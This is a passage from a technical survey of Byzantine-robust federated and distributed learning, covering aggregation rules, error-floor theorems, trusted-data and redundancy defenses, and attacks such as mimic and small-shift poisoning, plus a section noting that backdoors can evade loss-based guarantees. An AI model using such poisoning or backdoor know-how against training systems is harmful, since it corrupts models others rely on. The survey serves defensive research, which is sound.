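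| Geometric median | Small shifts (2019) | 31.9% | 32.3% | 72.3% |
| Geometric median | New attack | 37.8% | 43.3% | 52.6% |

Momentum largely defeated the small-shift attack, as the variance calculation predicts, but it helped much less against the new attack. The damage to centered clipping is consistent with its theorem, which covers at most 10% Byzantine workers. With two attackers among 25 workers (8%), which is within that limit, accuracy at β = 0.99 was 79.6%, about seven percentage points lower than under the small-shift attack, but the theorem's large constant allows far more damage than that.

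Özfatura and colleagues also dispute Karimireddy and colleagues' finding that centered clipping is stable for radii τ from 0.1 to 1,000. That finding came from tests without momentum. With momentum β = 0.99, τ = 0.1 and heterogeneous data, Özfatura and colleagues found that training could fail even when every worker was honest.

They respond to the attack with sequential centered clipping, which changes the reference point within each round. The server ranks the workers by the angle between their momentum and v, divides the ranking into clusters, and forms small groups by drawing one worker at random from each cluster. It processes the groups in sequence, averaging each group's momentums, clipping the average around the current reference point, and using the result as the next group's reference point. Attackers can calculate only the first group's reference point.

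With β = 0.9, this brought accuracy close to the level without an attack. It works less well when attackers fall into several clusters, because more than one of them can then end up in the same group. The tests used the new attack and four older ones, none of which was designed for sequential clipping, so they do not show how well it would work against an attacker who knows the procedure. A server can also use a different rule. In the table, the trimmed mean with momentum was 17 points more accurate than centered clipping under the new attack, although it too lost much of its accuracy.

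### The noise floor, with and without momentum

In April 2026, Ruan and colleagues calculated how much a server loses by going without momentum. Their results apply to every rule that meets the guarantee by Allouah and colleagues, a squared error of at most κ times the honest variance. Such a rule is called (f, κ)-robust. The theorems make three further assumptions:

- The average loss of the honest workers is smooth and cannot fall below some minimum.
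- Each honest worker's gradient is right on average for its own data, with noise that has variance at most σ² and is independent of the other workers' noise.
- The honest workers' true gradients differ from their average g by at most G² + B²‖g‖² in mean square, where κB² is sufficiently far below 1. If all workers draw from the same distribution, G and B are zero.

Let Δ be the amount by which the initial loss exceeds the minimum. Without momentum, and with a step size proportional to 1/√T, the average squared gradient over T rounds is at most of the order of

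(Δ + σ²)/((1 − κB²)√T) + κσ²/(1 − κB²) + κG²/(1 − κB²).

Only the first term shrinks as training continues. The other two make up the error floor, the part that more training cannot remove. If the workers send momentum with β = 1 − 32γL, where the step size γ is at most 1/(32L), the bound becomes

(Δ + (1 + κ)σ²)/((1 − κB²)√T) + κG²/(1 − κB²).

The floor caused by noise has disappeared, while the floor caused by heterogeneous data remains.

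Ruan and colleagues also proved that training without momentum cannot get below the noise floor in the worst case. For any κ and B with κB² below 1, they constructed a smooth problem with G = 0 and an (f, κ)-robust rule for which the expected squared gradient stays at least on the order of κσ²/(1 − κB²), however long training continues.

Suppose that B is also zero and that the rule always returns the honest average plus √κ times the honest standard deviation in a fixed direction, which is the largest error the definition allows. The combined vector is then zero where the true gradient has length √κ·σ, so training settles there with a squared gradient of κσ². If the workers use momentum, the honest variance falls to σ²(1 − β)/(1 + β), and the squared gradient falls in proportion, to a nineteenth of its previous value when β = 0.9. It approaches zero only if β approaches 1 as training gets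 longer. At the largest step size that the theorem allows for a run of T rounds, β is 1 − 1/√T, or 0.99 for 10,000 rounds and 0.999 for a million.

This lower bound applies to a rule built to be as bad as its κ permits. It shows that κ alone cannot guarantee anything better without momentum, but a particular rule, such as the trimmed mean, might do better than the bound. The 2021 lower bound by Karimireddy and colleagues covers every rule that keeps no records of individual workers, but its floor is proportional to f/n instead of κ. In the earlier example with 100 workers and f = 10, f/n is 0.1, close to the trimmed mean's κ of 0.14 but far below the median's 1.27. The two results therefore nearly agree for the trimmed mean, while the median's floor could be anywhere between the values they give.

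Ruan and colleagues tested the prediction on MNIST with 17 honest workers that held similar data and used minibatches of a single image. Without momentum, Krum, the trimmed mean, the median and the geometric median all did much worse than plain averaging, but with momentum they did about as well. When the workers held very different data and four of the 17 were Byzantine, momentum still helped against all three attacks, but a gap remained.

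## 2022 to 2026: Unequal data and the limits of any rule

Momentum removes the error caused by minibatch noise because the noise changes from round to round and largely cancels, but differences in data persist. A hospital that treats mostly children computes a different gradient in every round from one that treats mostly elderly patients, so its running average stays different too. Ruan and colleagues isolated this effect by giving 17 honest workers very different mixtures of digits and using minibatches of 64 images to keep noise low. Momentum then made almost no difference, and the robust rules still did noticeably worse than plain averaging, even without an attack.

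### Honest workers who look like attackers

Suppose 11 workers always send +1 and 10 always send −1, because their data differ. The average is about 0.05, but the median is +1 in every round. If the signs were random, as in the earlier example, these errors would tend to cancel across rounds.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, tested robust aggregation on MNIST with 20 honest workers and a dataset in which each digit was rarer than the one before. When workers held different digits, models trained with Krum or the medians learned only the two or three most common ones. Larger minibatches do not help, because they make each worker's gradient more precise but no more similar to the others.

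The same paper introduced an attack called mimic, in which all Byzantine workers copy one honest worker. Suppose ten honest workers send +1, ten send −1, and five attackers copy one of the workers sending +1. The average moves only from 0 to 0.2, but the median becomes +1 and stays there. The server cannot reject the copied vector as implausible, since an honest worker computed it from real data.

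The table shows accuracy on MNIST. In the mimic experiment, five of 25 workers were Byzantine and the digits were equally common.

| Rule | No attack, similar data | No attack, unequal data | Mimic, similar data | Mimic, unequal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 98.8% | 98.8% | 93.2% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 98.0% | 89.9% | 90.4% | 37.3% |
| Median | 97.7% | 80.4% | 90.8% | 64.3% |
| Geometric median | 98.6% | 82.6% | 92.9% | 78.9% |
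| Centered clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 93.2% | 91.5% |

### One measure for all rules

To compare rules on unequal data, Allouah and colleagues proposed (f, κ)-robustness in 2023. A rule F has this property if, for any n vectors and any group S of n − f of them,

‖F(v₁, …, vₙ) − v̄‖² ≤ κ × (1/(n − f)) Σ ‖vᵢ − v̄‖²,

where v̄ is the average of the group S and the sum runs over its members. The right-hand side is κ times the variance within the group. The bound must hold for every group of this size because the server does not know which one is honest. It makes no assumption about where the vectors come from, so it covers noise and unequal data alike.

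The definition implies the two conditions used in the momentum proofs in the last section. The variance is half the average squared distance between pairs, so an (f, κ)-robust rule meets Farhadkhani and colleagues' condition with λ = √(κ/2) and Karimireddy and colleagues' condition with a constant of κn/(2f). For the median and the trimmed mean, proving the bound for a single coordinate is enough, because squared errors and variances both add up over the coordinates. This is why κ does not depend on d.

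The coefficient also determines how well training can go. Suppose workers compute gradients on all their data, so that there is no noise, and the variance of the honest gradients never exceeds G². Allouah and colleagues proved that after T rounds with step size 1/L, the server can pick out a model whose squared gradient is at most

4κG² + 4LΔ/T,

where L limits how fast the gradient changes and Δ is the amount by which the initial loss exceeds the minimum. The second term vanishes with more training, and the first is the error floor.

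### No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f)

With 20 workers and f = 4, suppose 16 workers send 0 and four send 1.

- **The four are Byzantine.** The honest workers agree exactly, so their variance is zero and the rule must output 0.
- **Four of the workers at 0 are Byzantine.** The honest group now has 12 zeros and four ones. Its average is 0.25 and its variance is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875.

The server receives the same numbers in both cases, so it outputs 0 in both. In the second case the squared error is 0.0625, which is a third of the variance. No rule can therefore have a κ below 1/3 for these values of n and f. The same calculation with other numbers gives

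κ ≥ f/(n − 2f).

The limit is only 0.01 for one attacker among 100 workers, but it grows without bound as f approaches n/2.

Some rules have a κ far above this limit even when attackers are rare. Suppose ten honest workers send −1, ten send +1, and a single attacker sends +1. Krum, the median and the geometric median all output +1, so their squared error equals the honest variance and κ is at least 1, while the limit for one attacker among 21 workers is 0.05. The trimmed mean drops one value at each end and outputs 1/19, with a squared error of 0.003.

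### The best constant for each rule

A rule that is (f, κ)-robust for κ = 5 is also robust for κ = 8, so a large published κ may be due to a loose proof rather than a weak rule. In February 2026, Bareilles and colleagues removed this ambiguity by defining κ* as the smallest κ for which a rule is robust. It equals the largest possible ratio of squared error to variance, over all sets of vectors and all choices of the honest group. Any proof of robustness therefore gives an upper bound on κ*, and the ratio in any particular example gives a lower bound.

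They also gave the first proof that Multi-Krum is (f, κ)-robust. They define a vector's score as its average squared distance to its n − f nearest vectors, counting itself, which means one more neighbor than in the original Krum. The proof goes as follows:

1. An honest vector's score is no higher than its average squared distance to the honest group. Averaged over the group, that distance is twice the honest variance. The m lowest scores therefore average no more than this.
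2. At least n − 2f of any vector's n − f nearest vectors are honest, so a vector with a low score must lie near the honest average.
3. At most f of the m selected vectors are Byzantine, so their share of the average shrinks as m grows.

The result is

κ* ≤ (n − f)/(n − 2f) × min{ (√2 + 1)², (√((n − 2f)/m) + √(2f/m) + f/m)² }.

For n = 20 and f = 4, the factor in front is 16/12, or 1.33. Krum has m = 1, and the minimum is (√2 + 1)² = 5.83, so its bound is 7.77, compared with 8 in 2023. For Multi-Krum with m = 16, the second bracket is 0.866 + 0.707 + 0.25 = 1.823, whose square is 3.32, so the bound is 4.43. Averaging more vectors improves the bound only when m is at least 10.

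The table compares these figures with Allouah and colleagues' bounds for the other rules.

| Rule, n = 20 and f = 4 | Upper bound on κ* | Lower bound on κ* |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 2.67 | 0.33 |
| Multi-Krum, m = 16 | 4.43 | 1.33 |
| Median and geometric median | 7.11 | 1.29 |
| Krum | 7.77 | 1.29 |

Multi-Krum's lower bound comes from an example in which four workers send −1, twelve send 0 and four send 0.99. The workers at 0 have the lowest scores, and those at 0.99 score slightly lower than those at −1. Multi-Krum therefore discards the values of −1 and averages the rest, which gives about 0.25. If the workers at 0.99 are Byzantine and the others are honest, the honest average is −0.25, and Multi-Krum has the wrong sign because it discarded an honest minority and kept the attackers.

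Krum and the two medians do badly when 11 workers send 0 and nine send 1. All three output 0, but if four of the workers sending 0 are Byzantine, the honest workers' average is 0.56.

A randomly chosen honest vector has an expected squared error of one honest variance. All the upper bounds in the table are larger than that, so for a system of this size they guarantee less accuracy than the server would get by using one honest worker's vector at random, if it could identify an honest worker. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, report a better bound of 2f/(n − 3f) for a rule closely related to centered clipping. For this system it equals 1.0, which is below the lower bounds for Krum, Multi-Krum and both medians. Bareilles and colleagues leave open the exact κ* of the trimmed mean and the medians.

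### Mixing the vectors before aggregating them

If honest vectors are too far apart, the server can average some of them with one another before it applies a robust rule. Karimireddy and colleagues' method, bucketing, does this at random:

1. The server shuffles the n vectors.
2. It divides them into buckets of s vectors and averages each bucket.
3. It applies a robust rule to the averages.

Averaging workers' inputs in random buckets of s is much like the grouping that Chen, Su and Xu used against noise, but drawing new buckets in each round keeps the rule from always ignoring the same honest workers. Averaging divides the expected squared distance between honest inputs by s. But one Byzantine worker can spoil a whole bucket, so the share of bad inputs can be s times as large. With 20 workers and f = 4, buckets of two leave at least six clean averages out of ten, while buckets of three could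 leave only three out of seven.

Karimireddy and colleagues choose the largest bucket size, s, that keeps the share of buckets containing an attacker's vector within what the aggregation rule can tolerate. In their analysis, Krum tolerates less than a quarter, so with 20% attackers s must be 1, and bucketing only shuffles the vectors.

Allouah and colleagues proposed nearest-neighbor mixing (NNM), which involves no chance:

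1. For each vector, the server finds the n − f vectors nearest to it, counting the vector itself.
2. It replaces the vector with the average of these.
3. It applies a robust rule to the n averages.

Suppose 20 honest workers hold unequal data, and 12 send 0 and 8 send 1. The average is 0.4, but the median is 0. With buckets of two, the median is 0.5 in 92% of shuffles and lower in the rest. NNM with f = 4 replaces each 0 with the average of 12 zeros and 4 ones, or 0.25, and each 1 with 0.5, so the median is 0.25. Both methods give the minority some influence, and bucketing usually comes closer to the average.

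The order changes if four workers attack. Suppose ten honest workers send 0, six send 1 and the attackers send 1,000, so the honest average is 0.375. The 16 nearest vectors to any honest vector are the honest ones, so NNM replaces each honest vector with 0.375, and the median equals the honest average. With bucketing, the attackers land in four different buckets in 69% of shuffles. The median is then the midpoint of the two largest averages from buckets without attackers, and this midpoint is at least 0.5.

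Allouah and colleagues tested both methods on MNIST with 17 workers, four of them Byzantine. Each honest worker's images came mostly from a few classes. The table shows the lowest accuracy across five attacks: small shifts, two kinds of reversed gradients, wrong labels and mimic. Without attackers, averaging reached 98.0%.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With NNM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
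| Median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |

The two entries of 42.8% match because seventeen workers form nine buckets, and trimming four values from each end leaves only the median. NNM did not always give the highest accuracy. Under small shifts, the geometric median reached 92.0% alone and 81.3% with NNM, and bucketing gave that rule its highest accuracy under three of the other attacks. The figures are the best accuracy at any point in training, which a server without a test set could not identify.

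Theory does not explain these gains. Allouah and colleagues proved that NNM turns a rule's κ into at most

8f/(n − f) × (κ + 1).

With 100 workers and one attacker, this lowers Krum's coefficient from 6.1 to 0.57. With 20 workers and f = 4, it raises the coefficient from 8 to 18. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, point out that the formula guarantees an improvement only if f/n is below κ/(8 + 9κ), which is 10% for κ = 8. This threshold is below one ninth for any κ, but 24% of the workers in the MNIST experiment were Byzantine. Allouah and colleagues suspect that an analysis of average rather than worst cases would explain the results. Bucketing with buckets of two can reduce a breakdown point from one half to one quarter.

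NNM takes about as much computing time as Krum, because the server needs all pairwise distances. Centered clipping avoids this computation, and it did well in both of Karimireddy and colleagues' tests. But Wang and colleagues found that it fails against large outliers when the data are very unequal or there are many attackers. Shortening an outlier to length τ limits its influence but doesn't remove it, so attackers who all push in one direction still shift the result. With unequal data, τ has to be large, which makes the shift large too.

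Their own rule ignores vectors farther than τ from a reference point instead of shortening them. When 20% of workers are attackers and the reference point is correct, the theorem sets τ to twice the honest standard deviation, so the rule can still ignore an unusual honest worker. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2026) instead learn each worker's weight along with the model, and report consistent gains on highly unequal data.

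### When disagreement grows with the gradient

Much of this theory assumes that the variance of the honest workers' true gradients never exceeds a constant G². Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning: Tight Error Bounds and Breakdown Point under Data Heterogeneity*, showed that this assumption can be false even when the task is to fit a straight line. For example, if a model has one parameter θ, and one worker's loss is θ²/2 while a second worker's is constant, their gradients are θ and 0. The variance is θ²/4, which exceeds any constant if θ is large enough.

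They therefore used the looser limit from the last section, G² + B²‖g‖², where g is the average of the honest workers' true gradients. G measures the disagreement that remains at the best model, where g is zero, and B measures how fast disagreement grows away from that model. In the example, g is θ/2, so the limit holds with G = 0 and B = 1.

Under this condition the breakdown point is no longer one half. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee any bound on the error unless

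f/n < 1/(2 + B²).

| B² | Breakdown point | Largest f for 20 workers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 9 |
| 1 | 33% | 6 |
| 2 | 25% | 4 |
| 8 | 10% | 1 |
| 18 | 5% | 0 |

A simplified version of their construction shows why an honest majority may not be enough. Suppose that, of 20 workers, four have a loss with its minimum at 0, four have a loss of the same shape with its minimum at another point z, and twelve have a constant loss. The best model is 0 if the four workers with their minimum at z are Byzantine, and z if the four with their minimum at 0 are. The other twelve are honest in both cases, but their gradients are always zero, so the only evidence comes from two groups of equal size. Because z can be any distance from 0, an aggregation rule's error can be arbitrarily large.

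In either case, a quarter of the honest workers have some gradient h and the rest have zero. Their average is h/4 and their variance is 3h²/16, so B² = 3. The formula gives a breakdown point of 1/5, which equals the share of attackers.

For losses whose curvature is at least μ in every direction, they also proved that below the breakdown point, the final loss can exceed the minimum by at least

(G²/8μ) × f/(n − (2 + B²)f).

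For n = 20 and f = 4, the last factor is 0.33 if B² = 0, 0.5 if B² = 1, and 10 if B² = 2.9.

The size of B in practice is less clear. If the honest losses are convex and the steepest has ten times the curvature μ of the average loss, the paper shows that B² is at most 19. A value of 19 would put the breakdown point as low as 5%, but the actual B² may be smaller. In a line-fitting experiment with seven honest workers, each holding one data point, and three Byzantine workers, NNM with the trimmed mean withstood all four attacks tried.

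### Matching bounds on the error floor

Gaucher and colleagues treat the output of a robust rule as a gradient with a known error, which makes the floor from the last section easy to derive. Without noise, an (f, κ)-robust rule has a squared error of at most κ(G² + B²‖g‖²). A small step is certain to lower the loss as long as this is less than ‖g‖². Rearranging gives

‖g‖² > κG²/(1 − κB²),

provided κB² is below 1. Once the gradient is shorter than this, attackers may be able to stop further progress.

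In April 2026, Ruan and colleagues proved that this floor is unavoidable in the worst case, up to a constant factor. For any κ, G and B with κB² below 1, there is a problem and an (f, κ)-robust rule for which the final squared gradient stays on the order of this floor, with or without momentum. A particular rule may do better, as with their bound for noise.

The two limits fit together. If a rule had the best conceivable coefficient, κ = f/(n − 2f), the floor would be

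f/(n − (2 + B²)f) × G²,

which is Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues' bound for all methods, apart from constants. The condition κB² < 1 likewise becomes f/n < 1/(2 + B²). A better rule than those now known could therefore improve the floor only by a constant factor.

That constant matters for small systems. With 20 workers and f = 4, the general limit allows B² to approach 3, but the proved coefficients allow only 0.37 for the trimmed mean and 0.13 for Krum. Neither guarantee applies even to the two workers with the straight-line model, where B² is 1.

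### The cost of guessing f wrongly

A server has to set most of these rules for an assumed number of attackers, f̂, which it can easily get wrong. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, worked out what happens when f̂ differs from the true number, f.

If f̂, the assumed number of attackers, is too low, there may be no guarantee. A trimmed mean set for three attackers drops the three largest and three smallest values, so if four attackers send huge values, one stays in the average. Chen and colleagues proved that training can then diverge.

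If f̂ is too high, the rule remains robust but loses accuracy. Its coefficient is at least

f̂/(n − f − f̂),

and a combination of Krum and NNM reaches this order, with a constant of 84. With 20 workers, none of them Byzantine, the limit is 0 for f̂ = 0, 0.25 for f̂ = 4 and 0.82 for f̂ = 9. A rule set for four attackers must output 0 when 16 workers send 0 and four send 1, even if all 20 are honest and the right answer is 0.2.

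They tested the trimmed mean on CIFAR-10 with 16 workers. The Byzantine workers sent random vectors.

| Assumed f̂ | No attackers, similar data | No attackers, unequal data | Four attackers, similar data | Four attackers, unequal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.2% | 65.6% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 78.3% | 51.9% | 25.7% | 11.5% |
| 4 | 77.9% | 48.5% | 75.8% | 54.6% |
| 5 | 77.7% | 47.3% | 75.8% | 49.8% |
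| 7 | 77.9% | 43.4% | 74.0% | 43.7% |

Defending against four attackers when there are none lowers accuracy by about two percentage points if workers hold similar data, and by 17 if their data is unequal. Setting f̂, the assumed number of attackers, one too low is much worse than setting it one too high, so when an attack is expected, the higher estimate is safer. With unequal data, though, the safest setting reduces accuracy by a third if there is no attack. The attack tested was also crude. A subtler one might do less damage when f̂ is too low and more when it is correct.

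### The argument that large models cannot be made safe

*On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (2022), by El Mhamdi and colleagues, uses limits of this kind to argue that highly accurate large models cannot have strong security guarantees. It assumes that such models reach their best accuracy by memorizing their training data, much of which comes from users who differ greatly, some of whom may be fake. The paper argues that developers should not expect to eventually patch the resulting weaknesses without losing accuracy.

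The error floor cannot reach zero, but it may be too small to matter when attackers are rare. It is then proportional to f/n, the fraction of users who are malicious. With B = 0 and one malicious user in a thousand, the factor f/(n − 2f) is about 0.001.

G² can grow with the number of parameters, d, but Gaucher and colleagues note that some averaging methods achieve an error independent of d.

If a model is large enough to fit every honest user's data perfectly, then all honest gradients are zero at the same point, and G = 0. Karimireddy and colleagues showed that training can then reach the exact optimum, provided that honest gradients don't disagree too much elsewhere.

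That proviso is where the argument is strongest. Suppose one parameter matters only for an obscure fact, such as the history of a small village, and only k honest users have data about it. The other honest users' losses do not change with this parameter, like those of the twelve indifferent workers above. Then B² = (n − f − k)/k, and the condition f/n < 1/(2 + B²) simplifies to

f < k.

If ten users among a million know a fact, ten fake accounts can make a false version look equally credible. A server using a trimmed mean set for ten attackers drops the ten most extreme values at each end, including those from the ten users who know the fact, so the model never learns it. For such facts, the server must give up either accuracy or safety. Facts that appear in most users' data do not pose this problem.

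When k = 0, no honest user has data on the matter, so a single attacker is unopposed. Backdoors exploit this case, because honest data rarely contain the attacker's chosen trigger. Every theorem in this section measures success by the loss on honest users' data. A backdoor may leave that loss unchanged, so a model can meet the best possible bound and still contain one.

The conclusion assumes that the server has no information about the users except what they send. An operator who can check the village's history in an archive, or confirm that accounts belong to different people, has information that the theorems exclude. The conclusion also assumes that the model itself must store obscure facts. A system that looks them up in a vetted source when asked could answer correctly without learning them from unverified users, although the operator would then have to protect that source.

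## 2018 to 2026: Checking the workers instead of filtering their updates

The limits in the last section apply to a server that has only f and the n vectors it receives. Other methods give the server more information, such as a few clean examples of its own or gradients that several workers computed on the same data. Some of these methods tolerate a Byzantine majority, and others remove the Byzantine workers' influence completely. Each requires trusted data, extra computation or access to the workers' training data.

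### A small dataset that the server trusts

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, have the server collect a small clean dataset, usually of 100 examples, and train on it as if it were a worker. The server's own update, v₀, then serves as a reference:

1. The server computes the cosine of the angle between v₀ and each received update vᵢ. The trust score tᵢ is this cosine, or zero if the cosine is negative.
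2. It rescales every vᵢ to the length of v₀.
3. It averages the rescaled updates, using the trust scores as weights.

As a formula, the output is

F = Σᵢ tᵢ (‖v₀‖/‖vᵢ‖) vᵢ / Σᵢ tᵢ.

Suppose v₀ is (5, 0), two honest workers send (3, 4) and (4, −3), and three attackers send (−88, 62). The honest workers score 0.6 and 0.8, and the attackers score zero. The output is (3.57, 0), close to the honest average of (3.5, 0.5). Adding a thousand more such attackers would not change it. The attackers do better with a vector at 45 degrees to v₀, which scores 0.71. If all three send the same one, the output becomes (3.55, 2.13), which is 31 degrees away from v₀ but still mostly along it.

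This is how FLTrust can tolerate a dishonest majority. The output's component along v₀ is always ‖v₀‖ × Σtᵢ²/Σtᵢ, which is never negative. An attacker's update gets less weight the further its direction is from v₀, so the attacks with the most weight are the ones that help the server. If every honest update has a cosine of 0.5 with v₀, nine attackers for each honest worker can at most reduce this component from 0.5 to 0.24 times ‖v₀‖. But they can also push the model perpendicular to v₀ by about 0.68 times ‖v₀‖ in every round, so the server depends on small steps and an accurate v₀.

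In the main experiments, 20% of the workers were malicious and the attackers knew every honest update. Each test error in the table is the worst result on unequal data from four attacks on overall accuracy.

| Rule | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, worst attack | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 4% | 28% | 16% | 90% |
| Krum | 10% | 91% | 54% | 90% |
| Trimmed mean | 6% | 23% | 24% | 72% |
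| Median | 6% | 90% | 25% | 82% |
| FLTrust | 5% | 6% | 18% | 20% |

The server could not have done this alone. A model trained only on its 100 MNIST examples had an error of 21%.

One of the four attacks was adaptive. The attackers put FLTrust's formula into Fang and colleagues' optimization problem and searched for the most harmful directions. On CIFAR-10, FLTrust's error stayed close to its level without an attack, even when 60% of the workers were malicious. But the search was weak, because it tried 100 random directions for each malicious worker, and even the MNIST network has more than 100,000 parameters. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist.

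The method fails if the server's data are too unrepresentative. When 60% of the server's examples came from a single class, the adaptive attack raised the error on CIFAR-10 to 68%. At 80%, training failed even without an attack. An insider who poisons the server's dataset could do similar damage. Collecting clean data may also be difficult, since the server can't see users' data. Google solved this for its Gboard keyboard by asking employees to type with it. Ruan and colleagues leave trust-score methods out of their theory because clean data are often unavailable, and such methods do not fit the definition of (f, κ)-robustness.

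### An outside auditor

*FL-OA* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the reference dataset to a second company, which acts as an auditor. The server forwards every update to the auditor, which returns trust scores and rescaled updates. Honest workers also train with a correction that makes their updates more alike. The auditor scores each update using only the 30% of its parameters that are largest or differ most in size from other workers' values.

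In one test on CIFAR-10 with similar data, attackers reversed the signs of half of their parameters. The table shows the model's accuracy.

| Malicious workers | Averaging | With auditor |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85.4% | 85.8% |
| 50% | 54.2% | 73.9% |
| 60% | 47.1% | 71.2% |
| 70% | 19.7% | 66.7% |

None of the attacks took the audit into account. An attacker who knows the procedure could keep 70% of the parameters inconspicuous and hide harmful changes there. These parameters do not affect the direction check, but the server still adds them to the model. The design also lets the auditor, another company, see every worker's update, and assumes the auditor is honest because it has legal obligations and a reputation to protect.

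Both papers state a theorem that bounds the final error for any number of attackers, but the theorem guarantees nothing. Its proof allows the combined update to miss the true gradient by twice the gradient's own length, which is enough to reverse it. In Zhang and colleagues' version, each round multiplies the bound on the distance from the best model by

√(1 + γ²L² − γμ) + 2γL + (a positive term),

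where γ is the step size, μ the smallest curvature of the loss and L the largest. Because μ is at most L, the square root is at least 1 − γL/2, so the factor exceeds 1 for every step size and the bound grows instead of shrinking. FLTrust's version has the square root that results from γ = μ/(2L²), and the same problem.

### Keeping several candidate models

Without trusted data, a server facing a hostile majority can't tell which group of workers is honest, but it can keep one model for each group that might be. This approach is called list-decodable learning, a term from the theory of error-correcting codes. It guarantees only that at least one model on a short list is good.

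In 2025, Liu, Shan and colleagues, in *LiD-FL*, applied the idea to federated learning. The server keeps a list of q models and does the following in each round:

1. It sends a randomly chosen model from the list to one randomly chosen worker.
2. The worker trains the model and returns an update, which the server uses to create an additional candidate.
3. Every worker votes for one of the q + 1 candidates. Honest workers choose the one with the lowest loss on their own data.
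4. The server removes the candidate with the fewest votes.

If a fraction h of the workers are honest, q must be at least 1/h, rounded down. With 40% honest workers, the smallest allowed q is 2, which gives three candidates. If the honest workers all vote for the same one, it gets at least 40% of the votes. The other two share at most 60%, so one of them gets at most 30% and the good model stays.

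The drawback is slow training. A round makes progress only if the server picks both the best model and an honest worker, which happens in 20% of rounds in this example. With 10% honest workers and ten models, it happens in 1% of rounds. Each update also comes from a single worker, so there is no averaging to reduce noise. The convergence theorem assumes a strongly convex loss and similar data. With 10% honest workers, it also requires each worker's estimate of a model's loss to be accurate more than 99% of the time.

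Honest workers with different data may prefer different models, which could split their vote. Voting also does not protect against backdoors, because honest workers will vote for an attacker's model that performs slightly better on ordinary data but contains hidden behavior. At the end, each worker has to decide which model on the list to use.

### Giving several workers the same task

*DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) gives several workers the same examples so that honest workers' answers match exactly, which makes a majority vote possible again.

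Each gradient needs 2f + 1 copies. Suppose there are two attackers (f = 2) and four workers compute the same gradient. If two return g and the other two return g′, the server can't determine which pair is honest. With a fifth worker, at least three return the correct gradient. Every task needs five copies, because both attackers may be working on the same task, and it could be any of them. Chen and colleagues proved that no other encoding of the gradients needs less redundancy on average.

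With 15 workers and f = 2, the server could form three groups of five and give each group a third of the minibatch. It takes the majority answer from each group and adds the three answers. If the minibatch has 180 examples, each worker processes 60 instead of the 12 it would process without repetition. A second version works when the workers do not divide evenly into groups. The server arranges the tasks in a circle, gives each worker 2f + 1 consecutive tasks, and uses a Fourier transform to locate the false answers.

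The resulting model is identical to one trained without attackers, so none of the error floors in the last two sections apply. The experiments tested only two attacks, reversed gradients and constant vectors, but the proof covers any false answers from up to f workers, including adaptive ones. To affect the model, an attacker must corrupt more than f workers or poison the data before the server distributes it.

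The amount of computation limits the method to small f. In a test with 45 workers and f = 5 on ResNet-152, a large image network, computing gradients took 21 seconds per step instead of 1.6. Communication took even longer than computing the gradients, and the whole step took 68 seconds. Averaging took 30 seconds per step, and a geometric median took 254, mostly because of a slow calculation at the server. The redundancy also grows with the number of workers if a fixed fraction of them is Byzantine. At 10%, n workers do only as much useful work as n/(0.2n + 1) workers would without redundancy, which is less than five for any n.

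*DETOX* (2019) uses fewer copies. Small groups of workers vote first, which removes most of the bad gradients, and a robust rule such as Multi-Krum or the median then combines the groups' answers. This works well if the Byzantine workers are scattered at random. For example, if 45 workers form groups of three and ten are Byzantine, they control about 12% of the groups on average, compared with 22% of the workers. But an attacker who can choose which ten workers to corrupt can take two in each of five groups and control 33% of the 15 groups, so the redundancy makes the attack stronger.

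*ByzShield* (2020) assumes this kind of attacker, who knows every worker's tasks and chooses whom to corrupt in each round. It spreads the copies so that no small set of workers shares many tasks. This lowered the fraction of corrupted gradients by 36% on average compared with earlier schemes. A follow-up, *Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training* (2022), reports reductions of up to 99% for one of the attacks it studies, compared with both DETOX and no redundancy.

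### Spot checks among strangers

A server does not have to repeat every calculation. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2021) describes a way for volunteers to train a model over the internet without a trusted server. They all have the same public training data, and a public random seed determines each volunteer's minibatch, so anyone can recompute anyone else's gradient.

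In each round, the workers first publish hashes that commit them to their gradients. Each worker then combines one slice of everyone's gradients using centered clipping, which limits the damage from a single round. Next, the workers jointly choose some validators at random. Each validator recomputes another worker's gradient instead of computing its own next one. If a validator reports a mismatch, everyone else repeats the calculation and bans either the validator or the accused worker, whichever was lying.

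Suppose that 40 of 100 workers are Byzantine and that the draw assigns ten checks per round. A worker that sends a false gradient has a 10% chance of being checked and a 6% chance of being checked by an honest validator, so it can expect to send about 17 false gradients before the others ban it. Attacking less often postpones the ban but does not raise that number. The total damage therefore stays limited however long training lasts, whereas attackers facing an ordinary robust rule can do harm in every round.

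A worker could also cheat when combining its slice. In centered clipping, the workers' clipped differences from a correct result add up to zero, so the others can check for cheating without repeating the whole calculation. They draw a random direction, and each worker publishes one number, the component of its clipped difference along that direction. If these numbers do not add up to zero, someone has cheated. The extra communication grows with the square of the number of workers but not with the size of the model.

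The proof assumes that fewer than half of the workers are Byzantine and that their identities do not change. Gorbunov and colleagues also propose a test for newcomers against attackers who create fake identities, but it works only if the attackers' computing power is limited. The researchers tested the method on an image classifier and on ALBERT-large, a language model with about 18 million parameters, with almost half of the workers malicious. Comparing hashes requires repeating a computation exactly, which is difficult when volunteers have different graphics cards, because the cards can round numbers differently.

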